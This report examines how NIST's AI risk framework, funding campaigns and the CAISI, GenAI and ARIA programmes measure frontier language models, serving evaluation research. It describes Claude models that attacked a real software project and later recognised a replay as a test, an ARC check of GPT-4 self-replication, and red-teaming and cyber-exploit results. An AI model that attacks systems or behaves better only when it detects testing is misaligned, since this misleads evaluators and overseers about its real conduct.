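OpenAI therefore looked for dangerous abilities that could matter in many settings. According to the system card it published with GPT-4, it had more than 50 outside experts try to make the model misbehave. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The group found early versions ineffective at this, but it did not test the final version, which had improvements that might have helped. Measure calls for developers to document limits of this kind, but not to test for such abilities in the first place or to repeat the test on the version they release.

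The Manage function raises a different problem, because a risk that looks small to each customer may be large for society. Suppose 300 hospitals each use their own triage software, and each program fails badly on one day in 100, independently of the others. On an average day, three hospitals have trouble, and nearby hospitals can help. Now suppose all 300 programs depend on the same general-purpose model, and a fault in it makes them all fail on the same one day in 100. Each hospital's risk and the average number of failures stay the same, but when the model fails, all 300 hospitals have trouble at once and can't send patients to one another.

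Barrett and colleagues called these "correlated robustness failures". A hospital could follow every step of NIST's framework and still miss the problem, because it sees only its own software. The model's developer might know how many hospitals depend on the model, or only that several software companies buy access to it. NIST recognised in version 1.0 that the developer of a pre-trained model and the company that deploys it may see different risks, but it did not say which of them should add up the risks across all the customers.

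### Berkeley's profile for general-purpose models

The Berkeley researchers eventually wrote the guidance they had wanted from NIST, as a profile of the framework. They had already published a paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, in June 2022, and UC Berkeley had proposed that NIST copy parts of it into the Playbook. The first version of their profile appeared in November 2023. Version 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, followed in January 2025. It is mainly for developers of the largest and most advanced models.

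The profile keeps NIST's subcategories and explains what such a developer should do under each. Some of the additions answer the old disputes directly:

- Under Govern 2.1, a company takes responsibility for the risks it is best placed to deal with, because it has more information or ability to act than others in the supply chain. This makes the developer responsible for dangers inside the model, and the hospital for how its nurses use it.
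- Under Map 1.1 and Map 5.1, the developer looks for foreseeable misuses as well as intended uses, and considers whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe.
- Under Map 1.5, the developer sets limits on unacceptable risk. The profile refers here to the passage about stopping development that the group had asked NIST to keep.
- Under Measure 1.1, the developer has people attack the model to find its weaknesses, a practice known as red-teaming.

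The researchers also want developers to review these steps before each major decision to continue, including during development. Repeated review makes more sense for a frontier model than a single check before release, because new abilities can appear during training.

The profile is much more useful to a frontier developer than NIST's framework alone, but it has even less authority because it is a university's voluntary guidance on a framework that is itself voluntary. Developers still choose most of their own limits. NIST later covered some of the same topics in its 2024 Generative AI Profile, which lists AI help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons as a risk.

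Frontier developers mostly organised their safety policies around dangerous capabilities rather than NIST's four functions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023, named abilities to test for, such as helping to make biological weapons, and described the precautions a model would need if it reached a certain level. Both also described conditions under which the company would stop development. OpenAI, for example, would not develop a model further if its risk was still "critical" after safety measures. The companies judge their own models and can rewrite their policies, but a named capability with a planned response is easier to check than NIST's condition that "catastrophic risks are present".

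NIST's framework is easier to find in companies' general policies on responsible AI. Microsoft, for example, organised its 2024 report on how it builds AI products around the framework's four functions. A California law that took effect in January 2026 also gives the largest frontier developers a reason to cite the framework in their frontier policies, because they must now publish a safety framework and describe how they incorporate national and international standards. Citing NIST's framework could help a developer meet that requirement, but the developer would still have to choose its own tests for catastrophic risk.

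## Who asked for NIST to be paid to test frontier models, and what did they want?

By the time NIST released its framework in January 2023, a few people had been arguing for more than a year that governments should do some AI testing themselves. In August 2021, Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the general case in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Over the next two years, Clark and Anthropic turned the idea into a specific request that Congress pay NIST to build a standing test of language models.

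### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark thought AI kept surprising governments because officials had no steady supply of information about it. Engineers had worked on the techniques behind face recognition and fake videos for over a decade before the products spread, so officials could have anticipated them. Governments track inflation and road traffic continuously, but they consulted experts on AI only now and then, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow.

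They wanted governments to measure AI products already in use. They cited NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences in face recognition as an example of a good occasional audit, and wanted such audits to run continuously because companies keep updating their software. NIST's face recognition program now does something close to this.

They also wanted governments to follow research before it reached the market. Researchers publish their scores on public benchmarks, so an official can watch a field advance without asking any company for help. If image recognition software improved from 80% to 90% on a standard set of photographs but stayed at 20% on a deliberately difficult set, the official would learn that it was becoming more capable but not much more reliable. Tracking computing power could give an even earlier warning, since language models trained with more of it tend to be more capable,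 in both useful and harmful ways.

Whittlestone and Clark advised starting with small pilot projects, each meeting an existing need within government. They feared that a government would otherwise set up a measurement office whose results no policymaker used. Their suggestions included running contests to find weaknesses in widely used vision systems, keeping a national record of harms caused by AI, and assessing who controls the chips, data and skilled people that AI depends on. None of the pilots was a test of a frontier model, and Whittlestone and Clark did not specify which agency should do the work.

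In a footnote, they ruled out privileged access to companies' systems. Governments would examine what any customer could buy, although companies might share confidential information about security threats. This made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but governments would usually not see a dangerous model until its public release.

### How the three predictions turned out

Whittlestone and Clark made three predictions about what would happen if governments ignored their advice. Later events are only a rough test of those predictions, because governments did not ignore the advice entirely. Britain announced an AI safety taskforce in April 2023, and the United States announced its AI Safety Institute that November.

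The first prediction was that companies would exploit the lack of measurement to release harmful products, and that governments would lack the tools to respond. This was about half right. American police forces still publish so little about their use of face recognition that nobody can count the wrongful arrests. But the Federal Trade Commission didn't need a new AI metric to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using the technology in 2023. It is also hard to show that companies exploited the lack of measurement, rather than just sold products that nobody had tested properly.

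They also expected the gap between what companies and governments knew to grow until an unwelcome surprise led to hurried, badly informed laws. The surprise came with ChatGPT in late 2022. Clark told VentureBeat in April 2023 that most policymakers had started waking up to AI that year. The prediction about laws is harder to judge. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it two years later, which fits the prediction, though legislators replace laws for many reasons. Congress has instead erred by doing too little, and by late 2026 it had passed no general law on frontier models.

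The third prediction, that the private sector would pay for measurement schemes that served its own interests, has held up best. In 2023 Anthropic, Clark's employer, and OpenAI both adopted policies under which each company tests and judges its own models. But not all the outside testers were commercial. The Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4, is a nonprofit.

Congress also worried about private influence once NIST had an institute to run. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties objected to NIST's planned partnership with the RAND Corporation, a think tank, according to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*. They complained that NIST had announced no competition for the research grants. The report described RAND as tied to technology billionaires and the AI industry. This worry about wealthy backers is close to what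 Whittlestone and Clark had predicted, but not quite the same.

### Clark names NIST

On 29 September 2022, Jack Clark told the Senate Commerce Committee that AI systems needed testing both before and after release, and that the government could support this through NIST (Clark 2022, *Written Testimony of Jack Clark*). Testing after release mattered because developers do not know everything their models can do. After OpenAI released GPT-3, for example, outside users discovered that it could write simple computer programs.

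Clark used the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) as a model. NIST had begun giving developers figures on demographic differences in 2017, so Clark oversimplified in saying that it expanded the test to cover demographic groups after the 2018 *Gender Shades* audit had exposed the problem. The audit still supported Clark's argument, because it showed that outsiders with a modest test could find faults that large companies had missed.

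Clark suggested that NIST send out teams to learn where industry and universities most lacked good tests, and then build those tests. NIST could also search its draft risk management framework for methods worth turning into real evaluations. No one else seems to have proposed as directly that NIST fill the framework's largest gap with its own tests.

Clark also testified that training a frontier model cost from millions to tens of millions of dollars, and that the computing power used in the largest experiments had grown more than 300,000-fold since the early 2010s. Few universities could afford to keep up, so he wanted Congress to pair NIST's testbeds with the proposed National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power for academics.

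Clark did not name a sum for AI testing, but he urged Congress to fully fund the programs in the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that included AI testbeds at NIST. According to a footnote, one of Anthropic's models wrote nearly all of the conclusion, which contained this appeal.

### Anthropic's $15 million request

On 20 April 2023, two days after a congressional hearing on the Commerce Department's budget, Anthropic asked Congress to give NIST's AI programs $15 million and 22 positions more than they had in the 2023 fiscal year. Anthropic made the request in a memo, *Strengthening U.S. AI Innovation Through an Ambitious Investment in NIST* (2023), and calculated that the increase would double the number of NIST staff working on AI.

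NIST had already asked for $5 million of the money and about 11 of the positions that Anthropic requested, so Anthropic wanted Congress to add $10 million and 11 people to the administration's plan. The company reviewed NIST's past budget documents and found that Congress had last fully funded the agency's AI request for fiscal year 2020. Its figures were approximate because NIST sometimes combined AI with other programs.

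Anthropic listed seven kinds of work that the money could support:

- cataloguing the evaluations and benchmarks that companies and academics already use
- investigating whether those evaluations are scientifically valid
- designing new evaluations that avoid the weaknesses of the old ones
- developing technical standards for finding vulnerabilities in open-ended systems
- developing standards for what developers disclose about complex systems
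- working with allies on international standards
- developing and updating the AI Risk Management Framework

The second item could be more valuable than it sounds. A benchmark score can depend on how the tester set up the software, and a buyer comparing two companies' published scores could not know that. NIST has spent a century comparing instruments, so it is well suited to find such problems.

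Most of the seven items would produce catalogues, standards and guidance. A separate proposal covered testing the models themselves. NIST would centrally run a voluntary testbed, similar to FRVT but for large language models. Developers could use it to find risks before release and to compare their systems with the best available. This went beyond the 2021 paper, in which governments would have tested only what customers could buy.

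Anthropic left out the details that had made FRVT effective. It did not say whether NIST would publish bad scores under each company's name, or what NIST should do if it found something dangerous in an unreleased model. Clark also told VentureBeat that he hoped NIST would create "gold-standard public datasets." Public data would help smaller developers, but a testbed that used only public data would lack the protection FRVT gets from keeping its photographs secret.

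Anthropic's *An AI Policy Tool for Today* (2023), a post published with the memo, contrasted the company's idea with more dramatic proposals of the time, such as a new federal regulator or a pause in AI development. It called more money for NIST "shovel ready", meaning that work could start at once.

### Who else was asking?

Many groups made requests of NIST before November 2023, and most wanted guidance. Several trade associations, including the software industry's BSA, had asked NIST to write an AI framework, arguing in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Multi-Association Request for a NIST AI Framework* that it would help shape the global debate to America's benefit. In 2022, OpenAI asked for a principle on alignment. That September, the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, asked in its *BPC Response to NIST on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk* (2022) for clearer instructions and a section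 on who is accountable when AI causes harm. It did not ask for money or for tests of frontier models.

The request closest to Anthropic's came in May 2023 from the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a group of 26 experts that advises the president on AI. One of the 24 actions in its *NAIAC Year 1 Report* (2023) was "Fund NIST AI work". The committee pointed out that Congress had authorized more than $1 billion for several agencies' AI work under the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 but had not appropriated all of it. It said more money would let NIST set up testbeds for evaluating AI systems, take part in more standards work and hire staff. It did not propose an amount or single out frontier models.

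This support was not entirely independent, because Clark sat on the committee and NIST administered it. But the other members came from universities, companies and advocacy groups, and the committee presented the report as a consensus.

In a letter dated 13 July 2023, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) urged senators to fully fund NIST, the Census Bureau and NASA. The letter supported NIST's budget in general.

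Less than two weeks later, in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023), Anthropic's chief executive asked a Senate subcommittee for much more than the April memo had. He wanted the law to require every new model to pass safety tests during training and before release, starting with tests for national security risks such as help with biological weapons. In a six-month study of that risk with biosecurity experts, Anthropic had found that existing models could supply some of the hard-to-find knowledge needed for an attack, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei thought there was a substantial risk that models would supply all of it within two or three years.

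Amodei suggested that NIST oversee the testing, but NIST could not order a company to do anything. Congress would have had to either give NIST new powers, after which companies might have stopped cooperating with it, or have another agency enforce the results. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, preferred to give testing to outside experts or a new body, according to extracts in Godsoe's *US Senate pt. II*.

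Of all these requests, only Anthropic's combined a specific sum with a plan for NIST to test language models.

### What Congress provided

When the Commerce Department announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, Congress had given NIST no money for a testbed for frontier models. The next month, the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee called for timely funding in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023). By early January 2024, four senators, two from each party, had asked for $10 million to establish the institute, according to Akin Gump's *“Group of Four” Call on Appropriators to Fund AI Safety Institute* (2024).

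Congress provided this funding in March 2024, in the spending law for that fiscal year, which allowed NIST to spend "up to" $10 million on the institute. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) and its allies welcomed the money in a letter to senators, but noted that the same law cut NIST's overall budget by more than 10%. The institute's staff had a real budget, but NIST as a whole had a new job and less money.

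The same letter began a longer campaign. More than 90 organisations signed it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, according to *Leading Technology Advocacy Organizations Urge Congress to Support NIST Funding Request* (Gastfriend, 2024). They asked for an additional $47.7 million for NIST's AI research, standards and testing in the 2025 fiscal year, the amount NIST had requested. Anthropic and Google did not sign it. In October 2024, Anthropic did sign a letter from a coalition led by the Information Technology Industry Council (2024), which asked Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law and the resources to match. Congress passed no such law that year.

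In January 2025, *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (Robusto, 2025) repeated the request for $47.7 million on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The money would cover evaluations of frontier models as well as guidelines and standards. Robusto argued that no single company has a reason to develop measurement standards that all its competitors can use, so the government has to pay for them, as it did for the early internet. Robusto also warned that NIST's decaying buildings could force the agency to choose between its research and repairs that keep staff safe.

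At the same time, the group released a second memo calling for a voluntary national hub where people could report AI incidents, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Policy Recommendations*. More than three years earlier, Whittlestone and Clark had suggested piloting something similar.

A Senate committee had backed NIST's request in full, while the House proposed giving the agency $83.5 million less than it requested. Neither plan took effect. In March 2025 Congress extended the previous year's arrangements to the end of September, so the institute could again use up to $10 million. In May, Public Knowledge (2025) and 23 other organisations asked for the $47.7 million again, for the 2026 fiscal year. Anthropic was the only leading developer to sign.

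For 2026, Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI, including $10 million for the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These figures come from an April 2026 letter in which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 25 other signatories asked Congress to maintain and increase the funding. NIST's own figures for AI and for the center are each about $1 million higher. No leading developer signed this letter, and the signatories did not specify a target amount.

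The signatories' arguments also changed. They wrote about responsible development in 2024 and added national security in 2025. In 2026 they emphasised innovation and America's lead over other countries, and the word "safety" appeared only in one signatory's name. They were probably adapting to the new administration, which had removed the word from the institute's name in June 2025.

Some supporters have looked for money outside Congress. The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposed a foundation that could bring NIST more money and expertise, and do so more flexibly. If companies donated, developers might help pay for the body that tests them, so the proposal's call for strong ethics rules and oversight is essential.

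### A developer asking for its own examiner

Clark admitted to VentureBeat that it was "a little weird" for a company building large language models to lobby for an agency to measure them. A skeptic could say that Anthropic wanted a taxpayer-funded tester it could ignore, at a time when others were proposing regulators with binding powers. The tests would also have been useful to the company. Clark had told the Senate that Anthropic tried to run every outside test it could find and could not get enough of them. A developer that expects to do well on safety tests also benefits when a respected agency publishes the scores.

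Clark answered that leaving NIST without money would be worse, since companies would then do nearly all the evaluation because they were the ones paying for it. Government funding would bring academics and officials into the work. This argument holds whatever Anthropic's motives were, and Amodei's call for compulsory tests three months later is hard to reconcile with a plan to avoid regulation. Amodei accepted that strict tests might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary.

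Other supporters do seem to have valued NIST for its weakness. Reed (2024), writing to Congress for a trade group of app developers, supported more money for NIST partly because it would keep the development of standards "private sector-led".

A voluntary test can still put pressure on companies, as FRVT did by publishing every entrant's scores. The pressure from Anthropic's testbed would have depended mostly on a rule for publishing scores, which the company left out. Developers would risk embarrassment by entering if their scores were published, but otherwise NIST would be providing a free private service to some of the world's best-funded companies.

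### Was $15 million enough?

Clark had estimated that training one frontier model could cost up to tens of millions of dollars, so NIST's proposed increase might not have paid for a single training run. According to a WIRED report that AIPressRoom reposted, Britain's taskforce was to receive $126 million in seed funding, more than eight times NIST's proposed increase. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, said in the same report that NIST had far fewer resources than the developers of the best-known systems.

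But a tester does not have to train the models. NIST tested hundreds of commercial face recognition systems without ever building one. Running a finished model on a few thousand questions costs far less than training it, and the main expense is skilled people to write the questions and interpret the answers. For a program of a few dozen staff, 22 more positions would have made a large difference.

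The stronger objection is that funding stayed flat while the computing power used to train models grew quickly. Amodei estimated that developers used two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that training methods became about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these estimates imply that effective computing power grew roughly six to 20 times a year. Congress kept the institute and its successor at about $10 million for three years. Testing costs need not rise as fast as computing power, but models that can do more kinds of harm need more kinds of tests.

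Money would not have solved the problem of access either. Margaret Mitchell, also of Hugging Face, said in the same WIRED report that companies' growing secrecy about their models made measurement harder. With more money, NIST could have bought access to released products, but it would still have needed each developer's permission to look inside a model or test one before release.

### Could funding replace regulation?

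A lawmaker who votes to fund measurement can claim to have acted on AI without imposing requirements on anyone. Anthropic's April 2023 post anticipated this, describing measurement as necessary for effective regulation and as one tool among several, alongside independent audits and legislation. Amodei also linked measurement to regulation in July, arguing that funding measurement makes strict standards meaningful.

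Anthropic's best argument was that NIST already had staff, a legal mandate and a place in a spending bill that Congress passes every year, while designing a new regulator would have taken Congress months or years. Clark called funding NIST "a thing we could do today". The idea was as simple as Anthropic claimed, but Congress did not treat it as urgent. The $10 million took 11 months to arrive, and it came only after the White House had ordered NIST to do a long list of AI work.

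There is little evidence that the money took the place of rules. Ten million dollars a year is too little to justify inaction, and Congress might well have passed no rules without it. But Congress has acted on only half of what Amodei asked for. By late 2026 it had paid for three years of measurement, but no federal law required developers to submit a model for testing or to pass the tests.

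## Could NIST test language models as it tested face recognition?

Anthropic's 2023 proposal for a language model testbed used the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) as its example. FRVT had one fixed task with known answers. NIST kept the photographs secret and ran the software on its own computers. People agreed on what counted as an error, and companies gained from a high rank. Few of these conditions fully hold for frontier models, though testers have found partial replacements for most of them.

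### One task with known answers

In FRVT, government records showed whether two photographs were of the same person. People use frontier models for many different tasks, such as getting help to comfort a grieving friend or writing a business plan, and two experts could disagree about which of two answers is better.

Testers usually replace the missing task with many narrow ones that a computer can mark. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which succeeded the AI Safety Institute at NIST, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in April 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro is a Chinese "open-weight" model, which anyone can download. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In one, PortBench, the model rewrites a program in a different programming language, and hidden checks show whether the new version works.

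CAISI then combined the results with a method from school testing, which estimates each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty together. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, the chance of success is:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by 10. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a gap that multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

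CAISI gave the five fields equal weight, and other weights could produce a different ranking because a model can be further behind in some fields than in others. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, matched an American model from December 2025 overall but one from February 2026 in hacking. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so it was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in hacking.

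For some dangers, CAISI does not check whether a model's answers are correct. Its private biology test, for example, measures how often a model answers sensitive questions and how much relevant detail it gives. A model that invents a long, useless method could therefore look more dangerous than one that gives a short, correct answer.

### Keeping the questions secret

Developers train language models on much of the public internet, which includes published test questions and their answers, so testers still need secret questions. CAISI wrote PortBench itself and has not published it. These are some of its results from the DeepSeek evaluation:

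| Benchmark | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Public | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs) | Secret | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |

DeepSeek's own results suggested that its model was about as capable as leading American models released two months earlier, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, while CAISI had committed to its list in advance.

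DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 30 points lower on PortBench than on SWE-Bench Verified, and GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, scored 32 points lower. The drop in DeepSeek's score is therefore not enough to show that its model had seen the public questions. PortBench may be harder, and so better at separating strong models from weaker ones.

Test questions for language models are also harder to keep secret than the test data in FRVT was. To test a model that runs only on a company's servers, a tester has to send the questions to those servers. CAISI's abstract reasoning test used tasks that their makers call "semi-private" because a few outside parties may have seen them. Secret questions therefore become less useful as they are used, and someone has to keep paying for new ones.

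### Getting a copy of the model

NIST can run an open-weight model much as it ran face recognition software. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on cloud servers that it controlled. The developers of the leading American models do not release the weights, so CAISI could only send those models questions through an interface and receive answers.

When a tester uses a model through a company's interface, the company can change the model between tests and may add filters that block dangerous requests. To measure the American models' full capabilities, CAISI used versions unavailable to the public, with these filters switched off. It tested the models' safeguards separately, with the filters on.

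This makes some comparisons lopsided. In the safeguards tests, CAISI compared American models with filters to a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 without any protections Z.ai adds to its own service. CAISI warned that tests of Z.ai's service might give different results. The comparison is fair for someone worried about criminals downloading the model, but less fair for a business that plans to use it through Z.ai.

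Better technology might eventually let NIST test a model without having a copy of it. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST. OpenMined is a nonprofit that develops ways to run a test without the tester seeing the model or the developer seeing the questions.

### What counts as an error, and under what conditions?

A false match means the same thing to every face recognition company, but what counts as "helping with a cyberattack" is less clear. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, so its safeguards looked good. But when CAISI gave it ten practical tasks that involved building an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), it refused none. Both results are correct, but a buyer who saw only one would be misled.

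NIST ran face recognition software as the developer supplied it, but a language model's score depends on how the tester words the instructions, which tools the model can use, and how long it may work. CAISI's mathematics scores for GLM-5.2 were 5–10% lower without the wording Z.ai supplied. CAISI also tends to get lower scores on SWE-Bench Verified than other evaluators, which it attributes to differences in instructions, software and limits on how much text a model may process.

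Even the same tester can get different scores for the same model. On ExploitBench, a public test of models' ability to build exploits, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on 8 July 2026. Two weeks later, its joint report with Britain's AI Security Institute gave a score of 24%. Chance or a change in the set-up could explain this small gap, but an even smaller one could change the ranking of close competitors.

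In tests of dangerous abilities, high scores are more informative than low ones. A model that builds a working exploit has shown that it can, but if it fails, a patient criminal with better tools might still succeed with it.

In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026), Choong, Greene and colleagues at NIST and Carnegie Mellon University accept that truly like-for-like comparisons may be exceedingly difficult in real use. They turned examples from the financial industry, such as drafting reports of suspicious transactions, into 107 detailed test scenarios, and they recommend that testers explain how they chose each scenario. Such explanations help readers see why two scores differ, but don't make the scores comparable.

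### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had deliberately designed to detect emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. A language model may also behave differently during a test, even if nobody planned it.

Britain's AI Security Institute replayed a scenario in which a Claude model had attacked a real software project. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs more often described the scenario as a test. The improvement may be real, or it may have come partly from the models treating the scenario as a test.

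This matters most when testers want to know how a model will behave rather than what it can do. A model that solves a hard problem has shown that it can, whether or not it recognized the test. Testers can make scenarios more realistic, check the model's output for signs that it suspects a test, and keep monitoring it after release. None of these methods gives testers the full assurance they had in FRVT, where the software processed a visa photograph the same way in a test as at a border.

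### Tests that need secret knowledge

A tester needs to know how to build a nuclear weapon to judge whether a model's instructions for one would work. Much of that knowledge is classified, and the answer key would be dangerous. NIST can write such a test only with agencies that have the classified information, and it cannot publish the questions or, in some cases, the results.

The government has taken this approach to hacking. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, set up a classified test of models' cyber abilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) helps set the threshold and decides which models reach it. The government then asks participating developers for access to those models for up to 30 days before they go to the first "trusted partners",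 such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The Federation objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. It suggests that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. This would restore some independence while keeping the tests secret, but it would not bring back the public scores that made FRVT useful to buyers and embarrassing to weak companies.

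### Do developers gain from a good score?

A company that sells face recognition to border agencies has an obvious reason to want a high rank from NIST. Frontier developers also want high scores in mathematics and programming, but they can advertise their results on public benchmarks without NIST's help. A top score for hacking is more awkward for a developer, because it shows customers that the model is capable but also shows governments that it is dangerous.

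Government purchasing could strengthen the incentive. CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, evaluate AI at the point of purchase. Developers that wanted federal customers would then have a reason to do well in the evaluations, as face recognition companies did. The incentive would be weaker for developers that make most of their money elsewhere.

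### From a working group to an institute

In June 2023, NIST set up a public working group on generative AI, which more than 2,500 people eventually joined. Members advised NIST on applying the AI Risk Management Framework to systems that produce text and images, and their work contributed to the Generative AI Profile of 2024. The group used the framework's open, consensus-seeking method to produce guidance rather than test scores.

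The AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department announced that November during a summit in Britain, was a bigger departure. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, had founded the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for OpenAI. The institute also drew on NIST's own staff. Elham Tabassi, who had coordinated the framework, became its chief technology officer.

In August 2024, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Later that year, it and its British counterpart tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Governments therefore got the early access that Whittlestone and Clark had ruled out in 2021, but only because the companies agreed to it. Unlike a company entering FRVT, neither developer had to accept a standard test with a published ranking.

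### GenAI, a contest with an answer key

NIST GenAI, which began in spring 2024, stayed much closer to the old methods. As CDO Magazine explains, "generators" produce content and "discriminators" try to detect whether a machine made it. The organisers know where each text came from, so they can score the discriminators as objectively as they scored face recognition. They can also score a generator by how often it misleads the discriminators, without having to define good writing.

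*2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)* (Iyer, Seo and colleagues, 2025) reported the results for text. The team included George Awad, who had long run a yearly NIST test of software that searches video, and Yooyoung Lee, who had worked on the agency's tests for manipulated images. This kind of contest has a built-in weakness because each side's score depends on who else enters. A detector that catches 95% of machine-written texts in one round may catch far fewer when better generators enter. The contest also measures only whether people and machines write differently, which covers a small part of what a frontier model can do.

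### ARIA, a test with people in it

NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI program (ARIA) broke more sharply with FRVT. NIST tested applications built on language models and studied how people used them. Five organisations entered seven applications in the pilot, according to NIST. They included the travel planner, the spoiler-free television guide and the meal planner that Greenberg and colleagues scored with measurement trees. The evaluation plan by Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024), *Pilot Evaluation Plan*, required each one to go through all three kinds of test:

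- In model testing, NIST put prepared questions to the application. It asked the meal planner how to make hamburgers and hot dogs, then how to make them for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease.
- In red-teaming, people might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.
- In field testing, people used the application for an ordinary purpose of their own, such as planning a weekend away.

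The television task was a stand-in that let volunteers attack a safeguard without handling anything harmful. AFCEA, an association for defence and intelligence professionals, reported that an application that can be prompted to reveal an ending might also reveal private, dangerous or classified information. But developers probably work harder to protect weapons information than the plot of *Friends*, so a failure on one may be weak evidence about the other.

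The main difficulty was scoring the conversations. NIST (2025) had seven people annotate 508 conversations. Their 964 risk assessments included a question about whether the application had broken its rules by releasing forbidden content or withholding permitted content. The annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and could not tell 111 times. In the other 223 assessments, an earlier answer had made the question unnecessary.

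Yes answers made up 29% of the definite answers and 18% (49 of 267) of a separate set of "calibrated" answers. The two sets may cover different conversations, so calibration might not explain the whole gap. Still, FRVT's testers did not need a panel to decide whether a false match had occurred.

ARIA produced no ranking, and GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* notes that the program does not certify products either. The pilot showed that NIST could combine scripted tests, attacks and ordinary use in one evaluation, but it revealed much less about which applications people should trust.

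ARIA did draw some of its staff from NIST's earlier evaluations. Craig Greenberg, one of its designers, had worked on NIST's speaker recognition tests, in which software tries to identify people by their voices, and Mark Przybocki had worked on them too. NIST's *Theodore Jensen (Fed)* page lists Przybocki as a co-author of a manual for running similar evaluations.

Schwartz and Waters, who helped design the pilot, have since pursued the idea outside NIST. In *Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026), they argue that ordinary benchmarks treat differences in how people use AI as noise, when those differences often decide whether a product succeeds. A manager told that a system has an "11% hallucination rate", for instance, can't tell what it is 11% of or which users it applies to. Schwartz and Waters plan large trials in which panels of people use commercial systems for realistic tasks.

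NIST has moved in a similar direction. In August 2026, it published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a four-stage method that organisations can use to design their own tests. The method suits a hospital that wants to know whether a product works on its wards, but it doesn't provide the common test that let buyers compare hundreds of face recognition algorithms.

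### CAISI's published evaluations

CAISI's published reports come closest to what Anthropic asked for in 2023, though most of them concern Chinese models. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In December 2025, CAISI evaluated another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and scored how far its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. NIST had added questions since the DeepSeek report, so the censorship scores in the two reports are not comparable.

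By May 2026, CAISI's finding on cost had changed. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the American model CAISI judged most comparable. CAISI is part of NIST, which exists partly to help American industry, so its willingness to publish this result is some evidence of its impartiality.

For the joint study with Britain, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers built a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A successful attack required 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten attempts, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. One of them completed the attack in six of ten attempts and another in seven.

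On ExploitBench, the best American models reached the most serious outcome, the ability to run any code on the target, in about 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 reached it in none. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in. They noted that their test network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

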